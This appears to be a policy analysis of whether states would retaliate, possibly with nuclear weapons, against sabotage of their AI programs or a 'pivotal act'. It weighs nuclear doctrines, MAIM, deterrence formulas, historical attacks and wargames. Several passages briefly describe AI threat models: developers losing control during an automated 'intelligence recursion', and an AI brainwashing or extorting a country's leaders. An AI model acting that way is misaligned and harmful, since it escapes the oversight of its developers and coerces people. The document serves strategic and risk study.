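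Blinding the victim's networks is the most dangerous choice. The United States in 2018, Russia and North Korea all singled out attacks on nuclear command or related systems in their policies on nuclear retaliation, though those policies otherwise have little in common. An attacker could also hit these systems by accident, because they are entangled with non-nuclear ones. The United States no longer lists such attacks, but that does not mean it would tolerate them. It says it does not need to launch while under attack, because its forces can survive an initial strike. If that is true, its leaders would have more time than North Korea's to find out what had happened.

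Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act does not fit these categories well. Microscopic machines that burned GPUs and hurt nobody would not be nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether they would count as conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, Russia's condition on conventional attack might not apply even if Russia had lost advanced AI forever. But an attacker could not rely on that reading, because Russia's policy does not define weapons of mass destruction. Its leaders could decide that the machines qualified, and they can revise the policy at any time.

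### Whether declarations predict behavior

Some analysts treat these declarations mainly as signals of what a government wants its opponents to fear. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes Russia's 2024 policy as another attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine. It concludes that Russia lowered its declared threshold without making nuclear use in that war more likely. The timing supports this reading. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that Putin signed the policy as Ukraine was striking Russia's Bryansk region with longer-range American-made missiles. But he had previewed the changes in September, so he did not draft them in response to that strike.

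American officials also use declarations to influence opponents. The Department of Defense lists complicating an adversary's calculations among the aims of its 2022 policy. In January 2022, the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the statement did little to restrain Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the department considers the nuclear threats it has made since then inconsistent with the statement.

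The opposing view is that declarations bind the people who write war plans. Russia's policy binds every government body involved in nuclear deterrence, including the General Staff, which does the military planning. In 2022, the United States committed to updating its guidance on using nuclear weapons to match its new policy. The president approves that guidance, the secretary of defense approves the plans that follow from it, and lawyers check the plans against the law of war. This planning affects behavior because leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to decide and will mostly choose among options their officers have already prepared.

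Both views can be true, because a declaration may shape which responses are ready without revealing whether a president would order one. In the American review now under way, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argues that some existing nuclear options are so destructive that a president would probably refuse to use them, and he wants more limited ones. If he gets them, *w* (the chance that leaders decide to retaliate) could rise after a non-nuclear attack, even with no change in declared policy. The Arms Control Association notes that he and his colleague gave little indication of whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

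An attacker should therefore give more weight to a published condition than to the lack of one. Russia and North Korea have publicly warned against attacks on their nuclear command systems, and their officers have probably planned how to respond. No published condition covers a ruined training run, but that is little guide to what leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose a contest for control of the world's most powerful technology.

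None of these governments' published conditions for nuclear use names AI infrastructure as a vital interest. Russia's policy does not mention AI or computing, and the American policies of 2018 and 2022 do not single out data centers or AI developers. China's white paper discusses AI, but as a matter for international security governance. A leader may have gone further in a speech, and the existing terms are broad enough to cover AI infrastructure without a new declaration. France could decide during a crisis that its largest data center was a vital interest, and the United States could call an attack on its own data centers strategic. Naming data centers in advance would warn attackers more clearly, but it would also pressure the government to respond to sabotage that it might otherwise prefer to ignore.

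## Whether the attacked state would retaliate or back down

If an American operation wrecked most of China's large AI data centers overnight but left its nuclear forces alone, China's leaders could repair the damage where possible and say little. They could also attack American data centers, strike American forces with conventional weapons, put their own nuclear forces on alert, or use a nuclear weapon. Their choice would depend on what they thought the attack was for and what they expected the Americans to do next.

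Retaliating against the attacker's AI program might achieve very little. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the research organization RAND, writes in Kreps and colleagues that a state hoping to deter attacks on its AI through punishment would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI sector. The victim of a pivotal act would be in an even weaker position, because the attacker would have the better AI and probably the better-defended data centers. The attacker might still fear only the victim's nuclear weapons.

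### Bidding with risk

If two states can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat is suicidal, so the opponent may not believe it. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which a government makes an unintended nuclear war more likely. It can, for example, disperse its missile launchers, give local commanders more authority, or fight close to the other side's nuclear bases. This threat is easier to believe because leaders who would never order an all-out nuclear attack might still accept a 2 percent chance of one.

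These risks and the limited use of nuclear weapons are the bids in Fearon's auction. A simple calculation shows how much risk each side might accept. Suppose that, for a government, getting its way is *G* better than backing down and a nuclear war is *D* worse. Standing firm is the better choice as long as the risk of war stays below *G* / (*G* + *D*). If *D* is 100, a government whose *G* is 5 should back down once the risk passes about 5 percent, while one whose *G* is 50 should hold out until the risk reaches about 33 percent. The second government would therefore win the contest even if its army were much weaker. Fearon similarly argues that North Korea's Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him.

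Each side may believe it cares more than the other. Fearon expects the risk of nuclear war to rise with how strongly the two sides feel about the issue in dispute, and his examples are Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. Feelings in a dispute over AI could be at least as strong. If both sides thought their survival was at stake, each would accept a very high risk of nuclear war and expect the other to back down.

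### Why a finished attack might go unanswered

If an attack has already destroyed China's chips and the attacker wants nothing more, China may have nothing left to win by risking nuclear war. A nuclear launch would not restore the chips, and China could lose its cities as well as its data centers. In the calculation above, *G* might be only 2, in which case China should accept no more than about a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. A cautious government would protest, rebuild, and perhaps retaliate later in a milder way.

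A government that expects to recover within a year from an attack on its AI program has less reason to retaliate with nuclear weapons than one that has lost its only chance at AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that the country can avoid disaster however the race goes.

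Leaders might still retaliate out of anger or to deter another attack. The victim of a pivotal act would also still have something to fight over, because the attacker would have to permanently keep it from developing advanced AI. China could raise its nuclear alert level and demand that the United States stop interfering with new Chinese data centers or shut down some American ones. The two states would then begin escalating against each other after the attack, with China's whole future in AI at stake.

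The risk China's leaders should accept rises much more if they suspect that the attack on the data centers was the start of a conquest or a disarming first strike, because backing down then no longer looks safe. Let *s* be the probability they assign to nuclear war even if they back down. The highest risk they should accept by standing firm is then (*G* + *sD*) / (*G* + *D*). With *G* still at 2, *D* at 100 and *s* at 30 percent, that is about 31 percent, compared with 2 percent when *s* is zero.

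The leaders would also feel hurried. If they think the attacker will go after their missiles next, they may soon be unable to carry out their threats, so waiting for better information becomes dangerous. Fearon considers a deliberate disarming strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. This is somewhat reassuring because somebody would have to decide to retaliate, though that person could be acting on a mistaken belief.

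The attacker could promise that its aims were limited, but Delaney doubts that China would believe this from a United States on its way to a decisive lead, because the usual international pressures would no longer bind it once it had the lead. He suggests that American developers could build AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he expects the United States to resist limiting itself that way. One reason for China to be less afraid, he says, is that even with a decisive advantage, the United States might decide that disempowering China wasn't worthwhile, since it would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth, and face some risk from any surviving warheads. China's leaders would have to stake their survival on the United States reaching that conclusion.

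### The case for mutual sabotage

The theory of MAIM depends on states being able to attack each other's AI projects without starting a major war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate and defend it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and that some of these might undermine nuclear deterrence. They also argue that its rivals could not trust it to hold back. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise that the AI was for peaceful purposes.

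"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the danger will come through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one. The developers could also lose control of the AI, which would threaten their allies as much as their enemies. A rival that saw this happening would have a strong motive to disrupt it, and the means to do so, because AI developers have exposed data centers, poor security and a fragile supply of chips. A state that expected sabotage would avoid the recursion or negotiate.

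Hendrycks and Khoja regard the sabotage as self-defense because they see the state that makes a bid for total power as the aggressor. For their theory to hold, that state must decide that retaliation is not worth the risk and also stop the project that provoked the attack. These are separate decisions, since a government might accept the loss of a data center and start building another the next day, or it might retaliate first and agree to limits afterward.

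A pivotal act would probably be harder for its victim to accept than the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. Under MAIM, a state that is behind usually attacks the leader, and a leader that backs down remains a great power in rough balance with its rivals. In a pivotal act, the leader attacks every state behind it, and a victim that backed down would have to accept permanent inferiority.

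### Objections to MAIM, and the reply

The earliest detailed criticism was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). One of them restates the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: the threat is not credible, intelligence about a rival's AI would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

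*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that a nuclear launch is unmistakable but AI improves gradually, so a state can go a little further each month without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects to using fully automated AI research as the red line. By then the AI might be very close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, for example through a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, and rivals would have almost no time to respond. Even the developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor.

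Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and although that threshold is vague, no rival has tested it by taking down the American power grid.

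The power grid example shows that a vague threat can still make people careful, although nobody knows how much the nuclear threat contributes to the grid's safety. But the example also counts against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may also make rivals afraid to sabotage data centers. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar argument, citing the 2018 American policy on nuclear use to conclude that China could be risking nuclear war with a cyberattack alone. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

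Rehman and colleagues warn that a state could attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. MAIM's supporters expect threats of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections of their projects, but MIRI argues that a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

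Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would suffer from bad information, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to improve it. They are right that the problem is not unique to MAIM, since it would also affect an American laboratory considering a pivotal act. The laboratory might sincerely believe that a Chinese project was weeks from disaster. If the Chinese engineers knew that they were years away, their government would probably conclude that the talk of safety was a pretext.

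The remaining objections concern what sabotage can achieve. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI, which notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, expects attacks on AI to cause delays. A delay is a weak penalty for a government that believes it is racing for its survival. To deter such a government, an attacker would have to threaten things other than its AI, which makes escalation more likely. Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well keep going and risk an attack.

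In response, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a state that continued its project, because the state would have to spend money on protection and rivals could show how strongly they objected before doing anything drastic. They do not expect a government to pursue dominance whatever the consequences once it understood the likely response. They also say critics wrongly hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence, since MAIM works by disrupting a dangerous project and does not depend on retaliation or on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack).

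This is a fair reply to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but it leaves out the victim's response. A saboteur who stays hidden may escape retaliation, but cannot tell the victim how to make the sabotage stop. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

A government can try to decide its response in advance. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while hardening the projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. The commitment would be meant to convince rivals that *w*, the chance of retaliation, was close to 1. If a rival attacked anyway, the American president would have to carry out the threat or admit that it was a bluff.

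### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney has put numbers on the MAIM argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He breaks it into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. Given that expectation, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
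3. Given those attacks, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. All three are his personal judgments. He thinks China will follow American progress closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. China might also choose not to attack if it expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models. He thinks American voters would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But politicians might see giving in as weak, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

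Delaney's estimates can be multiplied even if the premises are not "largely independent," as he describes them, because the second and third estimates are conditional on the earlier premises. The multiplication is valid only if each estimate was made assuming the earlier premises hold. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response, so the third premise affects the second.

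A hypothetical case shows how much this could change the result. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, and China can partly tell whether it would. China attacks 80 percent of the time if the United States would back down and 30 percent of the time if it would not. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall, as in Delaney's estimate, but the United States now backs down after 80 percent of the attacks, and the final figure rises to about 34 percent.

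The dependence could also lower the total, because China is most likely to attack if superintelligence looks decisive, and American leaders would then be least willing to give it up. If that reduced the third estimate to 30 percent, the total would fall to about 13 percent. The calculation also omits the possibility that the threat works without an attack. Delaney says the United States might decide not to race visibly if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself.

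Delaney's estimates imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out a damaging attack and the United States refuses to back down. He does not calculate this figure, but it is the more important one for the risk of nuclear war. Most of these cases need not involve nuclear war, since the United States might simply continue its work in underground data centers, or retaliate with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. But in all of them, two nuclear-armed states would be in a confrontation after one had badly damaged the other.

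His 60 percent estimate that the United States would back down is probably too high for China facing an American pivotal act. He expects the United States to back down partly because both countries could remain important powers afterward, and because China might agree to limit its own AI in return. An American pivotal act would offer China neither continued importance nor limits on American AI.

### When leaders start preventive wars

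Mueller describes a preventive war as one that a state starts because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify variables that affect the risk of such a war and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low, but find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

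Scholars of preventive war generally look at how large a shift in power leaders expect, how soon they expect it and how sure they are. They also look at whether an attack would stop the shift, what the attacker would lose, and whether some peaceful option would work as well. Several of these factors could give a state that already has AGI more reason to attack than a state that is behind. Its leaders would know what the technology can do, while the other state's leaders would have to start a war based on a forecast. The state with AGI would also have better tools for the attack and might fear retaliation less.

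The finding counts against plans built around a pivotal act, which is an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI. The attacked state's leaders would know that the attacker had AGI and had just used it against them, so they would more easily believe the worst.

Leaders' beliefs about AI affect both whether a state attacks and how its target responds. The newsletter Import AI concludes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that teaching officials how much AI could change the world may also give them a reason to attack. Mueller notes that China's leaders might have no interest in stopping the Americans from reaching AGI first. They could instead steal what they could and count on being better at putting it to use. Leaders with that outlook would probably react more calmly to a limited attack than leaders who thought coming second meant the end of their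 state.

### How much an attacker would have to gain

The attacker has to anticipate all this before it acts. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for the gain that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

- **V*** is the smallest gain that makes the strike worthwhile.
- **I** is the cost of carrying out the strike.
- **D** is the loss from nuclear war if the strike fails.
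- **π** is the chance that the strike neutralizes the opponent's arsenal before the opponent can retaliate.

The formula comes from comparing a strike with waiting. An attacker that strikes gains V with probability π, loses D with probability 1 − π, and loses I in either case. Tan sets the value of waiting at zero because a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives. V* is the gain at which striking and waiting are equally good. The table uses D = 100 and I = 1.

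| Chance of success (π) | Gain needed (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 2 |
| 0.9 | About 12 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 910 |

For a strike with a 90 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, the attacker needs a gain about an eighth as large as the loss from nuclear war. At 50 percent, the gain must be larger than that loss. Modestly improving the victim's ability to retaliate can therefore make a strike much less attractive.

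An attack that hits only data centers leaves the victim's arsenal intact, so the outcome depends on whether the victim's leaders use it. The formula can be adapted to this case by replacing π with the chance that no retaliation comes, which is 1 − *wc* in this report's earlier notation. If the leaders have a 10 percent chance of deciding to retaliate and a 90 percent chance of being able to, the attacker needs a gain of about 11. If fear of a disarming strike raises the chance of deciding to retaliate to 50 percent, the gain needed rises to about 84.

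When applied to AI, the weakest assumption is that a government loses nothing by waiting. A government that thought a rival's AI might kill everyone or rule the world might expect to lose 60 by waiting. It would then attack at even odds of success, even if success brought no gain, because its expected loss from the strike would be only 51.

### Whether an AI race has a second strike

Tan uses the nuclear formula mainly as a contrast, arguing that the threat of catastrophe restrains states in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to deploy AGI. In his model of the race, π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the loss from a global disaster, and the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state expects −(1 − π)D, because the disaster would hit it too. Both expressions include −(1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with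 following.

Each state then wants to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, that threshold is 2, no matter how bad the disaster would be. But if D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 102. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the disaster gets worse. Tan calls this gap the "suicide region," where states race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

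Part of Tan's explanation is that an AI race has no credible second strike. A state that waits cannot stop its rival from causing a disaster, and if the rival's AI works, the rival will dominate the waiting state in every domain, including the military one. Tan assumes this total dominance when he sets up the model rather than deriving it.

Fearon expects a state without AGI could still destroy some of a stronger state's cities. If he is right, the loser of the race could still punish the winner, and could demand something in return for not doing so. Even in Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the state that deploys first does not cancel out. If the other state could impose an additional expected loss of 10 on the leader alone, the leader's threshold would rise from 2 to 22. The effect would be smaller if the leader fired back, because both states would then suffer some of the damage.

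Fearon has the stronger case on whether a state could still launch a second strike, at least for states with well-protected nuclear forces. He gives reasons for his view, while Tan assumes the opposite without arguing for it. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. His argument is also mainly about conquest and coercion over vital interests. A state could keep all its warheads and still be unwilling to use them in response to a rival deploying a better AI, so a race to deploy might go much as Tan describes. An attack on the state's own data centers would give it a clearer reason to threaten nuclear retaliation.

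The disagreement also affects how the attacked state would behave. Leaders who shared Fearon's confidence in their submarines and mobile missiles could take their time after an attack, because they would expect to still be able to retaliate a month later. They would have much less reason to wait if they thought that a rival with AGI would soon dominate them in everything.

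## What past attacks on nuclear-armed states and wargames show

No government is publicly known to have attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI program, so nobody has seen how leaders would respond. But states have attacked nuclear-armed states for other reasons, and researchers have run wargames in which players could use nuclear weapons. In five cases since 1969, attackers hit targets ranging from border guards to strategic bombers, and none of the attacks led to nuclear use.

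### China and the Soviet Union, 1969

In March 1969, less than five years after its first nuclear test, China attacked the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads. On March 2, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. Soviet forces retaliated with artillery and rockets two weeks later, and in August they wiped out a Chinese border unit in Xinjiang.

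Each side had now killed troops of a nuclear-armed state on land that state considered its own. A Soviet diplomat in Washington then asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Such an attack would have been a disarming first strike. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were seriously considering it or wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

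The two premiers met at Beijing's airport on September 11 and agreed to hold talks, but China's leaders then became more afraid, suspecting that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their forces, including their small nuclear force, on high alert. The talks opened on October 20, no attack came, and the crisis faded. The alert came about two months after the last serious fighting and was a response to what China's leaders thought the Soviet Union would do next. The same kind of delayed alarm could follow an attack on data centers.

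### The attack on Israel, 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Most analysts think Israel already had a few nuclear weapons. Egypt planned only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank, but Israel's leaders could not be sure of that. Within about a day, Syrian tanks were near the edge of the Golan, which overlooks northern Israel. Israel came closer to fearing for its survival than the attacked state did in any of the other four cases.

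Israel's leaders also seem to have come closer to considering nuclear weapons than leaders in the later cases did. A government adviser said decades later that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration on the second day of the war, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir turned him down. Other accounts say that Israel readied its nuclear-capable missiles, but the evidence is thin. If the adviser's account is right, a different prime minister might have accepted Dayan's proposal.

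Israel recovered within days, pushed the Syrians back and crossed the Suez Canal. It accepted a ceasefire in late October under American pressure. The clearest nuclear signal of the war came from the United States, which raised the alert level of its forces worldwide after the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the region. A government planning to attack one country's AI program would also have to consider that country's nuclear-armed allies.

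### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and another drone apparently attacked a radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Russia uses these radars to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Its published nuclear policy at the time allowed nuclear use after attacks on critical sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, so Ukraine had arguably met that condition. American officials told Ukraine they were worried about how Russia would react.

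Russia was holding exercises with tactical nuclear weapons that same week. It had announced them before the radar attacks, in response to Western statements about the war, so they are not evidence that Russia was reacting to the drones. But they show how hard it is to tell what prompted a nuclear signal when a government sends many of them.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine went further, using drones hidden in trucks to strike bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those destroyed. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine attacked them because Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia responded with large conventional attacks on Ukraine. No public evidence emerged that it had raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

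These strikes are strong evidence that an attack on part of a state's nuclear forces does not automatically trigger nuclear retaliation. But Russia had good reasons for restraint that a victim of a pivotal act might lack. Most of Russia's warheads were on land-based missiles and submarines that Ukraine could not reach, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia also thought it was winning, and it could punish Ukraine severely with conventional weapons.

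### India and Pakistan, May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on April 22, 2025, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India attacked nine sites it described as militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two air forces fought, and both countries launched drones and missiles. By May 10, India had hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

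India had not come close to the thresholds Kidwai described, such as destroying a large part of Pakistan's air force. The risk was that Pakistan would take the strike on Nur Khan as practice for an attack on its nuclear command. On May 10, Pakistan's prime minister was reported to have called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then said the meeting had not taken place. Pakistan may have intended the reports as a warning, perhaps mainly to get the United States involved, or officials may have been confused.

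The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day. President Donald Trump credited American mediation, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly. Both governments could claim victory at home, since India had struck targets deep in Pakistan and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft. A government that had permanently lost advanced AI would find it much harder to claim victory and stop fighting.

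### Missile attacks on Israel since 2024

Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, after an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Israel, the United States and other countries shot down nearly all of them. Iran signaled that it considered the matter closed, and Israel's response was small. In October 2024, Iran launched almost 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, starting a 12-day war in which Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran attacked Israel again during the 2026 war.

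Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has repeatedly fired ballistic missiles at nuclear-armed Israel, and Israel has responded with conventional weapons each time. Israel made no open nuclear threat after the 2024 and 2025 attacks, which is unsurprising for a government that will not confirm it has nuclear weapons. It also had little need to use nuclear weapons, because its defenses stopped most of the missiles and its air force could bomb Iran almost at will. The attacks show that ballistic missiles landing on a nuclear-armed state do not by themselves cause nuclear war. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the target feared that the missiles were nuclear, since Israel knew that Iran had no nuclear weapons.

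### How far the cases carry over to AI

Five attacks without nuclear use can rule out only a very high risk. If each attack had an independent chance *r* of leading to nuclear use, the chance that none of the five would do so is (1 − *r*)⁵. That is 59 percent if *r* is 10 percent, 17 percent if *r* is 30 percent, and 5 percent if *r* is about 45 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both the 10 percent used earlier for *w* and a risk of 1 percent. Even 20 comparable cases without nuclear use would be consistent with a risk of up to about 14 percent, using the same 5 percent threshold.

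The calculation also makes attacking a nuclear-armed state look safer than it is, because the attackers did not choose their targets at random. Egypt kept its aims small partly because it could not defeat Israel outright, and India described its first strikes as limited to militants. Leaders who expected a nuclear reply presumably dropped their plans, and those plans do not appear in the record. If the 1969 crisis had ended in a large nuclear war, there might have been no later cases to study. Governments also keep nuclear alerts secret, so some of these crises may have come closer to disaster than outsiders know.

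The biggest difference between these cases and an attack on a state's AI program is what the attacked state stood to lose. Nobody in these cases was trying to end a great power's chance at a decisive technology. Russia could replace a radar or do without a few bombers, whereas great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out. The nearest parallel is the attack on China's nuclear facilities that the Soviet Union never carried out. China put its nuclear forces on alert merely because it suspected that attack was coming.

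The cases are most useful as evidence against the claim that leaders use nuclear weapons as soon as an attacker crosses a declared red line. They fit Fearon's auction better, but that is less reassuring for a pivotal act because the victim would have far more at stake.

### Cyberattacks in surveys and crisis simulations

Attackers might hope to avoid retaliation by using cyberattacks instead of missiles, and research offers some support for this. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or during conflicts. Scholars have attributed this partly to the limited damage cyberattacks do. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) similarly conclude that a government is unlikely to answer a cyberattack with physical force except in rare circumstances, because such attacks usually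 do too little harm to the victim.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, chose how to respond in a crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted something more aggressive. In related games, players acting as China's leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

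If leaders show restraint only because cyberattacks do little damage, that restraint would probably disappear after an attack that ended a country's AI program. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider compared Americans' responses to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with similar effects. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. This suggests that some restraint could survive a very destructive cyberattack.

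A presentation from the Hoover Institution (2020) distinguishes how strong a threshold is from where it lies. Kreps and Schneider's result suggests that many Americans see a real threshold between cyberattacks and physical force, but it doesn't show how bad a cyberattack would have to be to justify a physical response. Survey respondents also risk nothing by answering, and no generals are pressing them to decide within minutes.

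*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes a situation that worries analysts more than an ordinary cyberattack, in which a state discovers during a crisis that its opponent has broken into its NC3. The state might mistake spying for attack preparations and strike first. An attack on AI computing could escalate by accident in this way, because the victim would search all its networks for intruders and might find some that had been there for years.

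### A wargame about attacks on nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested that fear with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state facing a neighbor of equal strength. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up an uprising, took over a border region and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan explaining their choices.

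The researchers gave some teams, chosen at random, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also told some teams, again chosen at random, that the neighbor had such a weapon against them. If fear of losing their nuclear forces drives leaders to strike first, teams that were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon should have been the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

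| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in first crisis | Used cyber weapon in second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Has the weapon, vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No weapon, vulnerable | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| No weapon, not vulnerable | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

The opposite happened. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only teams with the cyber weapon used them, and those that also felt safe did so most often. Many players on vulnerable teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work.

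These results rest on few teams, since only 9 percent used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six of those teams were in the first row of the table and three were in the second. The difference between those two rows could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is more convincing. If the weapon had no effect, the probability that all of the about nine teams that used nuclear weapons would be ones that had it would be well under 1 percent.

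The weapon seems to have made teams overconfident. The researchers described its uncertainties in nearly the same words they used for the vulnerability, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. A little over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon still included an attack on the neighbor's NC3 in their second plan. Of the 43 teams whose plans for that crisis discussed counterforce, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Players often chose the cyberattack because they thought it was covert and less likely to cause escalation.

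This is a warning mainly for the side carrying out a pivotal act. A government whose AI had found a way into a rival's nuclear networks would resemble the teams that had the weapon and felt safe. It might start with a plan to disable data centers and then decide to disable the missiles too, relying on a capability it could not fully test. The result also slightly weakens Brundage's warning about vulnerable states striking first. If about 28 teams were vulnerable and did not have the weapon, zero uses of nuclear weapons among them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent.

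Vulnerability also led some teams to plan to give lower-level commanders permission to launch, or to make launches automatic, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team authorized commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. If a real government had such a policy, an attacker that accidentally disrupted NC3 while disabling data centers could set off a nuclear launch that the country's leaders never ordered.

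Players were otherwise reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One player, acting as head of government, wrote that their team had overruled and impeached them for pushing to do so. Most teams remained reluctant even though an enemy had invaded their country and might have been about to use nuclear weapons first. This reluctance is probably the best experimental evidence that leaders might tolerate a very serious attack.

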